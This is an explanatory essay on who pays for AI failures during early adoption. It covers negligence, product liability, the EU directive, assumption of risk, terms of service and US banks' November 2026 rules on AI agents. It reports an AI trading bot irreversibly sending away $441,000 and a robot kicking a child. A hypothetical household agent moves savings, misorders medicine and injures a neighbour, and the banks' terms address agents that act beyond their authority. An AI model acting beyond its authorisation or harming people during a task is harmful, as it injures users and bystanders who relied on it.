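# Who Bears the Cost of AI Failures During the Early Adoption Period

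## How the law decides who pays when a new technology fails

Liability is a legal duty to pay for another person's loss. When an AI system fails, liability rules determine whether the cost falls on the injured person, the company that built the system, the business that deployed it, or somebody else. The question is hardest during the early adoption period, when people already use a technology but its failures are still poorly known and its versions change quickly. Some legal doctrines free a company from paying because nobody could have known of the danger when it sold the product, and others because the injured person accepted the danger. Supporters think these doctrines keep developers investing in safety, while critics think they push the cost of an immature technology onto its first users and bystanders.

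### Where a loss lies if nobody moves it

If no rule of liability applies, the injured person pays. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later sat on the US Supreme Court, gave the classic statement of this rule in 1881 in *Lecture III. Torts. Trespass and Negligence*, a chapter of *The Common Law*: "loss from accident must lie where it falls." He acknowledged that the state could instead act as a mutual insurance company and spread losses among all citizens, or make people pay for harm they cause regardless of fault. He defended the existing rule because people have to act and the public generally benefits when they do, and because shifting losses is expensive and should be done only where it brings a clear benefit. He also thought it unjust to make people pay for harm that no prudent person would have foreseen, which he compared to making them insure their neighbours against lightning.

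The Supreme Court had already applied this thinking to a new technology in *The Nitro-glycerine Case*, decided in its December 1872 term. In 1866 the express carrier Wells, Fargo & Co. accepted a wooden box in New York without asking what was in it. When the box reached San Francisco, it was leaking something that looked like sweet oil. The firm took it to its rented offices, as it routinely did with damaged freight, and an employee began opening it with a mallet and chisel. The nitroglycerine inside exploded, killing everyone present and wrecking parts of the building that the landlord had let to other tenants. Wells Fargo repaired its own rooms, at a cost of about $6,000, and the landlord sued for the rest. Chemists had known of nitroglycerine since 1847, but it had hardly left the laboratory before 1864, and the carrier neither knew of the danger nor had reason to suspect it. The Court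 held that the care required of a person depends on what that person knows. It found no negligence, so the landlord had to bear the remaining damage.

Eight days before the San Francisco explosion, another shipment of nitroglycerin had destroyed a steamer at Aspinwall, in Panama, but the news had not yet reached San Francisco. These accidents, and later ones elsewhere, led scientists to investigate the substance and made its properties common knowledge. The explosions that harmed the first victims thus led to knowledge that protected people who came later.

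Judges sometimes shifted such losses. In *Pierce v. Winsor* (1861), the federal circuit court in Massachusetts dealt with mastic, a product new to commerce, which changed during a sea voyage and spoiled the cargo stowed against it. The court reasoned that when neither side was actually at fault but the accident was not inevitable, the loss should fall on the party whose role in the transaction implied the knowledge to prevent it. For an immature technology, this is a very different starting point from leaving losses where they fall, because whoever was best placed to learn of the danger bears the loss that ignorance causes.

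English lawyers still start from the same principle as Holmes. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for digital business, published its legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The law firm Freshfields reported in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) that the taskforce thinks existing principles can deal with AI without a new regime, and that if no one is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", except in a narrow set of strict liability cases.

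### Contract, negligence and product liability

A claimant who wants to shift a loss to someone else has three main routes. One is contract, which rests on consent. As Holmes put it, people who break a promise pay because they agreed to carry that loss, unlike people who injure a stranger. According to Freshfields, the UK taskforce expects contract to be the main way companies in an AI supply chain divide liability among themselves, for instance through an indemnity, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. A contract can also take rights away, because the company that writes the terms can cap what it will pay.

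Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, and is part of tort, the law of wrongs that do not depend on a promise. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused a loss. Courts judge whether a developer took reasonable care by weighing the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of the safeguards, according to *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a commentary in the magazine AI Frontiers. Foreseeability matters most in AI cases. The UK taskforce thinks it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". It also thinks that companies building general-purpose models will usually not be liable for unforeseeable uses of them.

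Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. In its strict form, even a manufacturer who took every precaution may have to pay. American judges and scholars developed this approach in the mid-twentieth century. Dean Ball, a critic of the result, describes their reasoning in *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. The judges and scholars believed that ordinary buyers could not bargain with large manufacturers or prove what had gone wrong inside a factory, and that companies would invest in safety and insurance if they had to pay for accidents. Ball adds that since 1998, when the American Law Institute published influential guidance, claims about a product's design have become more like negligence claims.

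Whether AI counts as a product depends on the jurisdiction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the question as unsettled in the United States, where service providers are normally liable only for negligence. In Britain, Freshfields notes, strict liability probably matters only where a manufacturer has built AI into a physical object. In the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, settles the question by including software in its definition of a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

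### Failing to prove a claim and losing to a defence

A claimant can lose for lack of proof, as the landlord did in 1872, or can prove their case and still lose because the defendant proves some further fact, which American lawyers call an affirmative defence. In *Amelio v. Yazoo Manufacturing Co* (1983), a lawnmower injury case, the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois explained that a defendant who raises one generally admits the complaint's allegations and then asserts facts that would defeat recovery. According to the torts textbook chapter *Affirmative Defenses to Negligence*, even a claimant who has proved the whole claim with complete certainty loses if the defendant shows that each element of the defence is more likely true than not.

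Procedural rules list the main defences. An older text of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* includes assumption of risk, the defence that the injured person knowingly and voluntarily accepted the danger. Missouri's rule on *Affirmative Defenses* (1973) adds comparative fault, which divides damages by each party's share of the blame. It also adds "state of the art as provided by statute", the argument that the product was as safe as knowledge or technology allowed when it was sold.

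Under comparative fault, a claimant's share of the blame often only reduces the award, but many American states award nothing to claimants who carry more than half the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research by Best and Donohue, which found that juries in those states were less likely to assign victims more than 50% of the blame than juries in states without a cut-off. Jurors may be adjusting the blame to reach a result they think fair, but other differences between the states could explain the gap.

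Who has to prove a point matters a great deal when the facts are unclear, as they usually are in an early period. Suppose nobody can establish whether any test would have revealed a flaw. In negligence, the claimant has to prove carelessness, so the claim fails. Under the European directive, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect was undiscoverable, but here it can't prove that, so the defence fails.

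The directive also eases the claimant's burden of proof. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly proposes that, for AI agents, missing or selectively kept logs should count as evidence of a design defect if a developer or deployer controlled the logging.

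### What makes a period early

Carriers of nitroglycerine in 1866 had no accident record to consult and did not know how it failed, and AI systems present some of the same difficulty. Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, explains in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that errors are unavoidable in a system that people use often enough, that developers cannot predict how it will respond to every input, and that each further gain in accuracy requires far more data and time than the one before. Developers therefore eventually stop testing while flaws remain. Herbosch also thinks that lawyers exaggerate the unpredictability, because the general type of output from existing systems is foreseeable even when the particular output is not. If he is right, fewer failures will qualify as unforeseeable than developers might hope.

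Risks are hard to price without accident data, which Ball points out is by definition unavailable for new goods. The researchers whom Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed for *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* see accurate pricing of agents' risks as the real bottleneck for schemes that would repay users. Frequent new versions make pricing harder, since last year's accident rate may be of little use to an insurer assessing this year's model. They also make it unclear which date a court should use when judging the product. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product, through updates or otherwise, the European directive uses the moment when that control ended.

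Users cannot yet judge the risks they take on when they use an AI agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, and that the user can foresee only the obvious steps. That makes it hard to call the user careless. The paper predicts that this will change as the dangers of agents become common knowledge, so users may face more blame as the technology matures.

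### A household agent and its hidden flaw

For example, a company, the developer, might build an AI agent for the home, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own once someone has given it a goal. The deployer is a home-services firm that connects the agent to customers' bank accounts, pharmacies and robot mowers, and sells the package by subscription. The user is a subscriber who lets the agent pay bills, order medicines and cut the grass. The neighbour is a third party, someone who neither bought the system nor chose to use it.

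The agent has a hidden flaw that sometimes makes it carry a value from one task into another when it has many tasks open. In one week, it puts an old account number into a transfer and sends the user's savings to a stranger. It copies the dose of one medicine into the order for another, and the user ends up in hospital. Then it loads the wrong boundary into the mower, which crosses the property line and injures the neighbour.

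Two such failures were reported in 2026. In February, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), in the OECD's incident monitor, described a bot that misread a plea for a small donation and irreversibly sent a social media user all its crypto, worth $441,000. In June, the Slovak journalist Herda (2026) reported in *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* that a robot had kicked a small child in the stomach during a tour.

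Such a failure is difficult to trace to one company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that harms are hard to link to particular design choices. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reports that under Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, developers and deployers share liability according to their relative fault, but only in certain discrimination cases. The European directive treats a firm that puts its own name on a product as a manufacturer, which would include a deployer that sells the agent under its own brand.

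The user's lost savings are the hardest loss to recover. They are a pure economic loss, meaning one that does not result from injury or property damage, and the directive does not cover it. Courts in negligence cases are also reluctant to award damages for such losses unless the parties had some special relationship. The user may have a claim in contract, depending on the terms, so Lichtenberg overstates the law in writing that nobody currently has to pay back a user whose agent loses $10,000 in a botched currency trade.

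Liability for the two injuries depends a lot on who could have known about the flaw. If the developer's engineers saw it in their own tests and released the agent anyway, the harm was foreseeable and a negligence claim is strong. The developer's best defence is that it warned the user, who carried on regardless, but the neighbour received no such warning.

If nobody saw the flaw but a test under heavy load would have exposed it, a negligence claim depends on whether a reasonable developer would have run that test. Herbosch's point about rising costs matters here, because a developer could find almost any flaw by spending enough on testing. Under the European directive, claimants don't have to show carelessness, and the manufacturer cannot argue that the flaw was undiscoverable, because the test would have exposed it.

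Lawyers call a flaw a development risk if no test or theory available to anyone could have revealed it. A negligence claim over such a flaw fails for lack of proof, as the San Francisco landlord's did. The user and the neighbour could still show a defect under the directive, which presumes one after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The manufacturer could then raise the development risks defence, the European rule that frees a producer from liability for undiscoverable defects. If that defence succeeds, the user pays for the hospital stay and the neighbour for the injury, unless insurance or the public covers the cost.

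A flaw can also change category within days, from undiscoverable to known. After the first accident, the developer may learn all about the flaw while the agent is still running in thousands of homes and the developer can still update it.

The defences that depend on agreement or on the victim's own conduct mostly affect the user, but the two that depend on the limits of knowledge can also defeat the neighbour's claim.

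| Defence | User's lost savings | User's hospital stay | Neighbour's injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption of risk | Possible, if the user knew of the danger and accepted it | Possible, on the same condition | Rarely; the neighbour accepted nothing |
| Contract terms that cap or waive liability | Yes, often the main obstacle | Sometimes, but not against a claim under the EU directive | No; the neighbour signed nothing |
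| Comparative fault | Possible, if the user was careless | Possible, if the user was careless | Only for the neighbour's own carelessness |
| State of the art (mainly US) | Seldom arises, because product liability rarely covers this loss | Yes | Yes |
| Development risks defence (EU) | Does not arise, because the directive excludes this loss | Yes | Yes |

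## Assumption of risk: when using a new technology counts as accepting its dangers

Traditionally, assumption of risk defeats the whole claim of a person who knew of a danger and chose to face it. Courts in the United States first accepted the defence in 1842, in workers' disputes with employers, and applied it freely in the early twentieth century. In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), a man who fell on a moving belt at an amusement park lost his case in New York. The ride's name, the Flopper, was displayed above the gate, and visitors could learn what it did from others' experience.

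People choose AI products just as freely, but they seldom see the danger as clearly. Amy Stein, a law professor at the University of Florida, examined the consequences in *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

### Knowledge and choice

Under the usual American test, the defendant has to prove that the claimant knew the facts that made the situation dangerous, knew that it was dangerous, understood the nature and extent of the danger, and faced it voluntarily. Lawyers usually shorten this to two elements, knowledge and voluntariness.

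Most courts judge knowledge subjectively, so the jury decides what this particular claimant understood, given their age and experience. To decide whether the claimant was careless, the jury instead compares them with a reasonable person. A user can therefore be careless without having assumed any risk. In 2019 a New York appeal court refused to apply the defence to a child who had climbed on the same playground equipment for over four years, because the child still did not appreciate the risk. In practice, though, jurors often infer knowledge from the claimant's experience and from how obvious the danger was.

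Voluntariness is easy to prove when someone buys a gadget for their own use. It is harder to prove at work, where the employer picks the tools, and some courts doubt that employees act voluntarily if they would lose their job by refusing. Reflexive acts are not treated as voluntary either. In 1978, an Illinois court held that a person's unthinking contact with a meat-slicing machine was not a considered choice.

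### Three forms, and what comparative fault left of them

In express assumption of risk, the claimant agrees to accept the risk, usually by signing a waiver before an activity such as bungee jumping. Contract law largely determines whether an AI company's terms of service can have the same effect.

In implied assumption of risk, there is no agreement, and the court infers acceptance from the claimant's conduct. In the primary form, the danger is part of the activity and the defendant was not careless. For example, a skier who simply falls has no claim against the resort, because the resort had no duty to protect skiers from falls. This is not strictly an affirmative defence, since the claim fails because the defendant had no duty, but some courts treat it as one.

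In the secondary form, the defendant was careless, and the claimant saw the resulting danger and carried on. Suppose the home-services firm in the household example negligently supplied a mower with a broken boundary sensor, and the subscriber noticed the fault and ran the mower anyway. The firm is at fault, and the subscriber may be too.

Most of the doctrine's decline has come in this secondary form. When states adopted comparative fault, many folded it into the new system, so that knowingly taking a risk reduces the award instead of eliminating it. But a person can knowingly take a risk without being at fault. Stein repeats the standard examples of a man who runs into a burning building to save a child and another who runs in to fetch a favourite hat. A jury can blame the man who wanted the hat and reduce his damages. The rescuer understood the danger equally well but did nothing unreasonable,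 and courts disagree about whether he should recover. Simons argues more generally in *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (2002) that consent is a separate reason for denying a claim and does not reduce to the victim's fault.

In product liability cases, courts generally don't let a manufacturer argue that the user failed to discover a defect, but they allow a limited assumption of risk defence. Many require the manufacturer to show that the user's decision to use the product despite the risk was unreasonable.

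Stein finds that forty-eight of the fifty states keep some form of the assumption of risk defence. Only Massachusetts and Connecticut have abolished it completely by statute. Eleven jurisdictions keep every form, while over half the country has rejected parts of it, mostly the secondary form.

The figure of forty-eight, which Stein takes from a law firm's 2015 survey of premises liability, counts a state that enforces only express agreements the same as one that keeps the whole doctrine. It can therefore exaggerate how widely the full doctrine survives. Stein names Texas among the large states where the express and primary forms both bar recovery, but the 1999 Texas case she cites recognises the express form and not the implied one, with a statutory exception for activities involving certain animals. The Florida case she cites concerns contracts and contact sports. In such states, a waiver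 or comparative fault threatens an AI user's claim more than the classic defence does.

### The early user's dilemma

The defence requires that a person understood a danger and voluntarily accepted it. Early users almost by definition choose the technology voluntarily, often eagerly, but they seldom understand its dangers. Stein shows that this leaves courts with an awkward choice.

If courts read the knowledge requirement broadly, a defendant can argue that everyone knows new technology is risky, and that the buyer had safer alternatives but decided the benefits were worth the risk. Most early users would then lose. If courts read it narrowly, the defendant has to prove that someone with no training in computing understood how a machine-learning system might fail, which even its developers often do not know. The defence would then almost never succeed.

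Judges dealing with earlier inventions tended to adopt the narrow reading, with an exception for experts. Stein collected these cases to illustrate the reasoning, so they don't show how often each side won, but the electricity cases are consistent. In *Giraudi v. Electric Improvement Co.* (1895), a hotel labourer in California burned himself on exposed wires. The court called electricity "a dangerous force, and one not generally understood", and required the company to take very great care. The legal question was whether the labourer had been careless, not whether he had assumed the risk, but his ignorance decided it. In 1909 Montana's highest court held that a carpenter who died of an electric shock had not assumed the risk, since he was no electrician and did not know that the work was unsafe. Ten years later, the North Carolina court reached the opposite result for an electrician who had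 worked with wires for more than a decade.

The ultralight aircraft case, *Benson v. American Aerolights* (1985), is more worrying for users of AI. A federal court in Illinois held that the claimant had assumed the risk even though he was flying a new kind of ultralight. It relied on his earlier experience with light aircraft and on the training he had "presumably" received before flying solo. A court could reason the same way about someone who had used last year's AI agent every day. The comparison is weak, however, because a pilot who moves to a new aircraft still faces familiar dangers such as stalls and bad landings, while a new version of an AI model may fail in ways its predecessor did not.

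Cases about industrial robots show how much direct evidence of knowledge matters. In *Broyles v. Kasper Machine Co.* (2013), a worker tried to repair a carpet-forming machine himself. He bypassed every safety precaution, ignored his training and admitted knowing that he could get hurt. The federal appeals court held that he had assumed the risk, regardless of any defect in the design. In an earlier Connecticut case, an electrician put his ladder too close to a robot that was being tested, refused to move it when workers told him to, and was knocked off by the robot. The jury assigned him only 2% of the blame and awarded over $3.5 million, because the supervisor on duty knew little about robots.

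### Ordinary risks and defects

A user who accepts the risks of a new technology does not normally accept its defects. In *Dahl v. Atritech* (2008), a federal court in Minnesota held that a patient who agreed to an experimental device had accepted the ordinary complications of the surgery, but not negligence or a defective design. Alabama's highest court has required proof that the claimant had actually discovered the defect. The defence can still succeed when the user notices signs of a defect before the accident. Oklahoma's highest court let a jury consider it where a driver had noticed the car veering off the road before a faulty stabiliser bar caused the crash.

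This rule should protect AI users from most hidden flaws, but defects are harder to identify in AI than in a car. A broken stabiliser bar differs from the one the manufacturer meant to fit, whereas a model that gives a false answer may be working as well as any model of its kind. If errors are unavoidable in a heavily used system, as Herbosch argues, a developer will call the error an ordinary risk of AI, while the user will say that a simple check would have caught it. The court's choice between those descriptions may settle whether the developer can use assumption of risk as a defence.

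### Whether "AI makes mistakes" is knowledge of a risk

Most people who use AI now know that it makes mistakes. A developer could argue that they have therefore accepted whatever mistake injures them.

The best precedent against this argument is *Gardner v. Brillion Iron Works* (2014). The court held that an experienced mechanic did not assume the risk of a flame caused by drilling into the machine in front of him just because he knew the general dangers of welding. A 1988 Oklahoma decision likewise held that a person who knows of a danger does not assume the risk without fully appreciating it.

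In *Baker v. Chrysler Corp.* (1976), by contrast, a California appeal court said that requiring the defendant to prove the claimant knew of the actual defect was too demanding. It contrasted this with the claimant's knowledge that "he was placing himself in danger". There is some sense in that, since few motorists could explain how an engine works but all of them know what a crash can do. Stein thinks that AI users could similarly learn, from experience and other users' reports, to judge the risks of systems they don't understand.

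Whether a user has accepted a danger should depend on what went wrong. Chatbots that invent legal citations have been in the news for years, so a lawyer who files a chatbot's citations unchecked has accepted something very close to what happened. But someone who knows only that AI systems make mistakes would not know that a household agent might copy the dose of one medicine into the order for another. They would not know the kind of error, how often it occurs or how much harm it does, so they would not meet the traditional test, which requires a claimant to appreciate "the nature and extent of the danger".

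The assumption-of-risk defence is weakest while a technology is new, so users will probably lose some protection over time. In the primary form of the defence, a court can treat a risk as accepted because it is common knowledge or would be obvious to a reasonable person, without proof that the claimant knew of it. Each well-publicised failure therefore makes the next user's claim a little harder.

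To prove that the user knew of the danger, a developer has to show that the danger was knowable, which helps the user argue that the developer should have foreseen it too. If nobody could have discovered the flaw, the user couldn't have known about it. Defendants may plead inconsistent defences, but a jury may not believe that a customer understood something the company's engineers had missed.

### AI cases since 2025

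No American court appears to have decided since the start of 2025 whether the user of an AI system assumed the risk of its failure. The nearest case is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025), George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign, killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside a parked vehicle, and severely injured her friend. Tesla blamed McGee. In June 2025 the judge, Beth Bloom, sent the main design claims to trial, and in August a jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The judgment required Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

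The claimants were bystanders, so the case did not depend on whether a driver had accepted Autopilot's dangers. The evidence still shows how hard it might be to prove that a driver knew those dangers, even after many warnings. The car had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times in three months, mostly a sign that he was not paying attention. Yet he testified that he had expected the system to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). The judge let the failure-to-warn claim go forward partly because owners might struggle to find the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. Under a subjective test, juries might disagree about whether to believe McGee or to conclude that the 23 lockouts had taught him the dangers.

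Tesla might not have needed the assumption-of-risk defence if the plaintiff had been McGee. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that a driver with 67% of the blame would collect nothing in most states. Drivers' cases may also settle before any ruling. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, counted at least four more Autopilot settlements after the verdict. It also reported that in another case, which Tesla settled before trial, a federal judge had found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading". A name that misleads drivers makes it harder to show that they understood the system's limits.

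A suit against OpenAI could test the assumption-of-risk defence for chatbots. According to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), the claimant in *Craddock v. OpenAI* says that ChatGPT wrote incomplete confidentiality agreements, which she then sent to manufacturers. She also says she questioned its truthfulness in a session that ran from midnight until 5 a.m. in July 2025. OpenAI could argue that anyone who doubts a chatbot but keeps relying on it accepts the consequences. She could answer that, despite her general doubts, she did not know which protection was missing from a contract. The dates would also matter, because doubts that arose after she sent the agreements would not show what she knew when she sent them.

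In the lawsuit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI argued in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars developers and users of AI from defending themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without that defense, companies may have more reason to argue about what the injured person knew.

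### Borrowing from informed consent

Stein wants to keep assumption of risk for AI but make it fairer, using the law of informed consent as a model. A doctor must tell a patient about the risks of a procedure before the patient can validly agree to it. Regulations for clinical trials spell out what researchers must disclose, and an Illinois law requires written notice and a signed release before a company collects someone's biometric data, such as a finger scan. In 2020 a federal court in Illinois rejected an employer's argument that a worker had accepted the privacy risks of finger-scan timekeeping simply by taking the job. The court quoted the statute's finding that the full ramifications of biometric technology are not yet known, which is also true of many AI systems.

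Stein worries that the present subjective test rewards people for staying ignorant of dangers that others understand, and that courts applying it could reject the defence in nearly every AI case. She proposes two changes. First, courts would build a duty of disclosure into the defence, so that a developer who had not properly explained the risks would struggle to use it. Second, courts would keep the subjective test only for users with specialised knowledge, and juries would hold ordinary users to what a reasonable person would have known.

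The disclosure half is attractive because a developer could use the defence only by giving early users the information they lack. But no developer can disclose a flaw that nobody has found, and Stein concedes that few people read the manual for a drone or a robot vacuum cleaner. Doctors also owe patients a loyalty that sellers do not owe customers, and must describe the alternatives to the treatment they recommend.

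The reasonable-person half of Stein's proposal is more doubtful. In medical cases, courts use that standard mainly to decide whether a properly informed patient would have refused the treatment. Stein would use it to decide what the user knew. A person who truly did not understand a danger could then lose for having consented to it, which greatly stretches the meaning of "consent". The best reply is that the standard would do little harm at first, because a reasonable person knows little about a new technology, and would be fair once a developer had explained the danger plainly. That reply works only if the two changes are adopted together. Stein discusses disclosure mainly for product liability and the reasonable-person standard mainly for negligence. Without a firm link between them, the reasonable-person standard would mostly help developers.

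### The case against using the defence at all

In *Risks Not Assumed* (UC Davis Law Review, 2026), Chamberlain argues that assumption of risk should not apply to harm from AI. Chamberlain's reasons are that modern AI is so new that many people are unaware of its dangers, and that the harms fall outside the doctrine's purposes and settled limits. Chamberlain also argues that allowing the defence would return the doctrine to its harmful older form and let developers escape liability completely. Chamberlain does not want to stop AI development or rule out every limit on liability, but thinks companies should develop AI thoughtfully and reasonably or face the consequences.

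The knowledge requirement already protects people who don't know about a danger, so a ban on the defense would matter most for people who do, such as an engineer who has read the incident reports on an experimental robot and plays with it at home. If the engineer behaved foolishly, comparative fault would limit their recovery. But if playing with the robot was reasonable, there is no fault to compare, and the engineer would recover in full for an injury from a danger they understood and wanted to face. Simons's argument about consent applies directly to this engineer.

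Whether that result is wrong depends on what liability is for. If the aim is to make developers pay for what they learn from releasing immature products, the engineer's state of mind matters less. If the aim is to compensate people for risks that others imposed on them, the engineer has a weak claim. But for ordinary users in the early period, Chamberlain's ban and a strictly applied subjective test would usually produce the same result. The ban would mainly help by stopping judges from gradually adopting the broad reading as AI becomes familiar.

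### The household agent

The household agent lost the user's savings through a misplaced account number before it caused either injury. At that point the user knew at most that AI makes mistakes, which should not be enough under the subjective test to show that the user accepted the risk.

The hospital stay is less clear, because the user may have noticed the missing savings before the agent ordered the medicine. If so, the developer can argue that the user saw the agent fail and left it running. But the developer would still have to prove that the user realised an agent that got an account number wrong might also get a dose wrong, and most people who found money missing would sooner suspect fraud or a bank error. A subscriber who was a software engineer and had traced the fault would be in the same position as the North Carolina electrician. For anyone else, a jury might reduce the award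 for carelessness, but the complete defence should fail.

The assumption-of-risk defense would be stronger if the developer had sent customers a specific warning, for example that values could move between tasks when many were open and that they should stop using the agent for medicines. But such a warning would also prove that the developer knew of the flaw while it kept the service running.

Courts have occasionally allowed the assumption of risk defence against bystanders who could see or hear the danger coming, but a user's knowledge of the danger does not count against a bystander.

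## Terms of service, waivers and instructions to supervise

To rely on its terms of service, a company normally has to prove only that the customer accepted them, and a click is usually enough. It does not have to prove what the injured person knew, as it would if it pleaded assumption of risk. Very few people read what they accept. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked software shoppers online for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Terms of service can therefore leave a loss with a user who would easily have defeated an assumption of risk defence.

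### The clauses that move a loss

An "as is" clause removes promises the law would otherwise add to a sale. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model sales law that nearly every American state has adopted, a merchant's goods come with an implied promise that they are fit for ordinary use. Selling them "as is" normally cancels that promise, and courts have often applied the same rules to software. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 and Anthropic's of 2025 both contained such a clause. A customer who gets a wrong answer therefore has little basis for a contract claim, because the company did not promise that its answers would be correct.

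A cap limits what the company pays if it is liable anyway. OpenAI's 2024 terms capped liability at the greater of $100 and the customer's payments over the previous twelve months. Anthropic's used the same $100 floor but counted only six months of payments. A subscriber who paid OpenAI $20 a month and lost $50,000 could recover at most $240. The online banking agreement that Citi (2026) updated in November is stricter. The customer's only remedy is "replacement of any browser or other software provided by Citibank", unless the bank was grossly negligent, acted with wilful misconduct or failed to carry out a transfer properly.

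Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private decision-maker. The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May required arbitration for most disputes, and customers also gave up jury trials and class actions. Losing the right to a class action often matters most, since hardly anyone will pursue a $300 claim alone. The US Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal law overrides state rules against class-action waivers. Arbitration can also keep failures from becoming known during the early period. Nobody could hide the nitroglycerine explosions of 1866, and scientists learned from them, but an arbitrator's private award sets no precedent, and other users may never learn from it that a system fails in a particular way.

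An AI company may indemnify its customers or require them to indemnify it. Anthropic promised in its commercial terms to defend paying businesses against claims that the model's output infringed copyright or other intellectual property. That promise does not cover a business whose customer loses money or ends up in hospital because of a wrong output. OpenAI's 2024 terms required business users to cover its losses from outsiders' claims over their use of the service, and its March 2023 terms had required the same of every user.

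Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use*, anyone who uses the bank's systems to reach data about accounts they do not own must indemnify the bank for the resulting losses, including the cost of a data breach. The bank counts the access itself as agreement, so a company that runs AI agents for the bank's customers could fall within the clause without clicking a button. The clause might not be enforceable. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to bind people to terms they could see only by scrolling further down a web page than they needed to.

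### What large banks told customers in November 2026

In October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside AI agents from customer accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, Fortune). Citi had a similar policy (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America was limiting access until it had worked out who would ultimately be liable for payments that an AI authorised.

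All three banks then warned customers that they might have to bear the cost of an agent's mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026), published on 29 November. The terms matter even at banks that block agents, because a bank can only block the ones it detects.

Citi's new section on outside agents is the most detailed. It cautions customers against using them. If a customer gives an agent a password anyway, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You", even if the agent acted against the customer's instructions. The customer has to monitor the agent and is responsible for its misinterpretations, unintended actions and actions beyond its authority. If the agent leaks the password, Citi also treats the actions of whoever obtains it as authorised, and it disclaims any duty to investigate.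 None of this applies to AI tools that Citi provides.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced a softer term, effective 24 November, under which requests sent through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". JPMorgan Chase's website terms make users responsible when an agent makes errors, takes unintended actions or exceeds its authority, much as Citi's do.

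Wells Fargo already applied a similar rule to customers' human delegates. It treated all of a delegate's actions as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", and made the customer solely responsible for supervising the delegate. But a customer usually knows the delegate, can ask for an explanation and can sue a delegate who goes too far. The customer of an AI agent can sue only the company behind it, which has probably capped its liability at a few months' subscription fees.

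The banks have a reasonable case. A bank receives a valid password and an apparently ordinary instruction. It did not choose the agent, and it cannot see what the customer asked the agent to do. If it had to refund every mistake, its other customers would be paying for the errors of software that somebody else built. The banks also have a commercial reason to discourage agents. Albu reports that lenders told regulators agents could move idle deposits into products paying more interest.

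In June 2026, before any of these changes, a member of Congress was asking whether the law was ready for payments that AI agents get wrong (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026). By early December, regulators were reportedly examining whether the banks' liability policies were unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

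### The federal rules on unauthorised transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cap what consumers lose to unauthorised transfers, and a bank cannot raise these caps in its terms of service. Someone who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of learning about the theft loses at most $50, and someone who reports later normally loses at most $500. A consumer who leaves an unauthorised transfer on a statement unreported for more than sixty days can lose more. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, does not raise these limits. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, and the Act forbids agreements in which consumers waive their rights under it.

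All of this depends on which transfers count as unauthorised. The Act excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or code, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official commentary on Regulation E applies the exclusion even when that person exceeds their authority. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade body for retail banks, relies on this rule to argue that the liability limits may not apply once a consumer has given payment credentials to an agent. If the CBA is right, the banks' terms mostly repeat existing law where an agent simply makes a mistake.

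The rule is hard to apply to software because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could argue that the consumer gave the password to the company running the agent, which is an organisation. If the agent runs on the consumer's own computer, the bank could argue that the consumer made the transfer with a tool, so no other person initiated it. Neither argument is certain to succeed, but together they make it difficult for the consumer to win a case over an ordinary malfunction.

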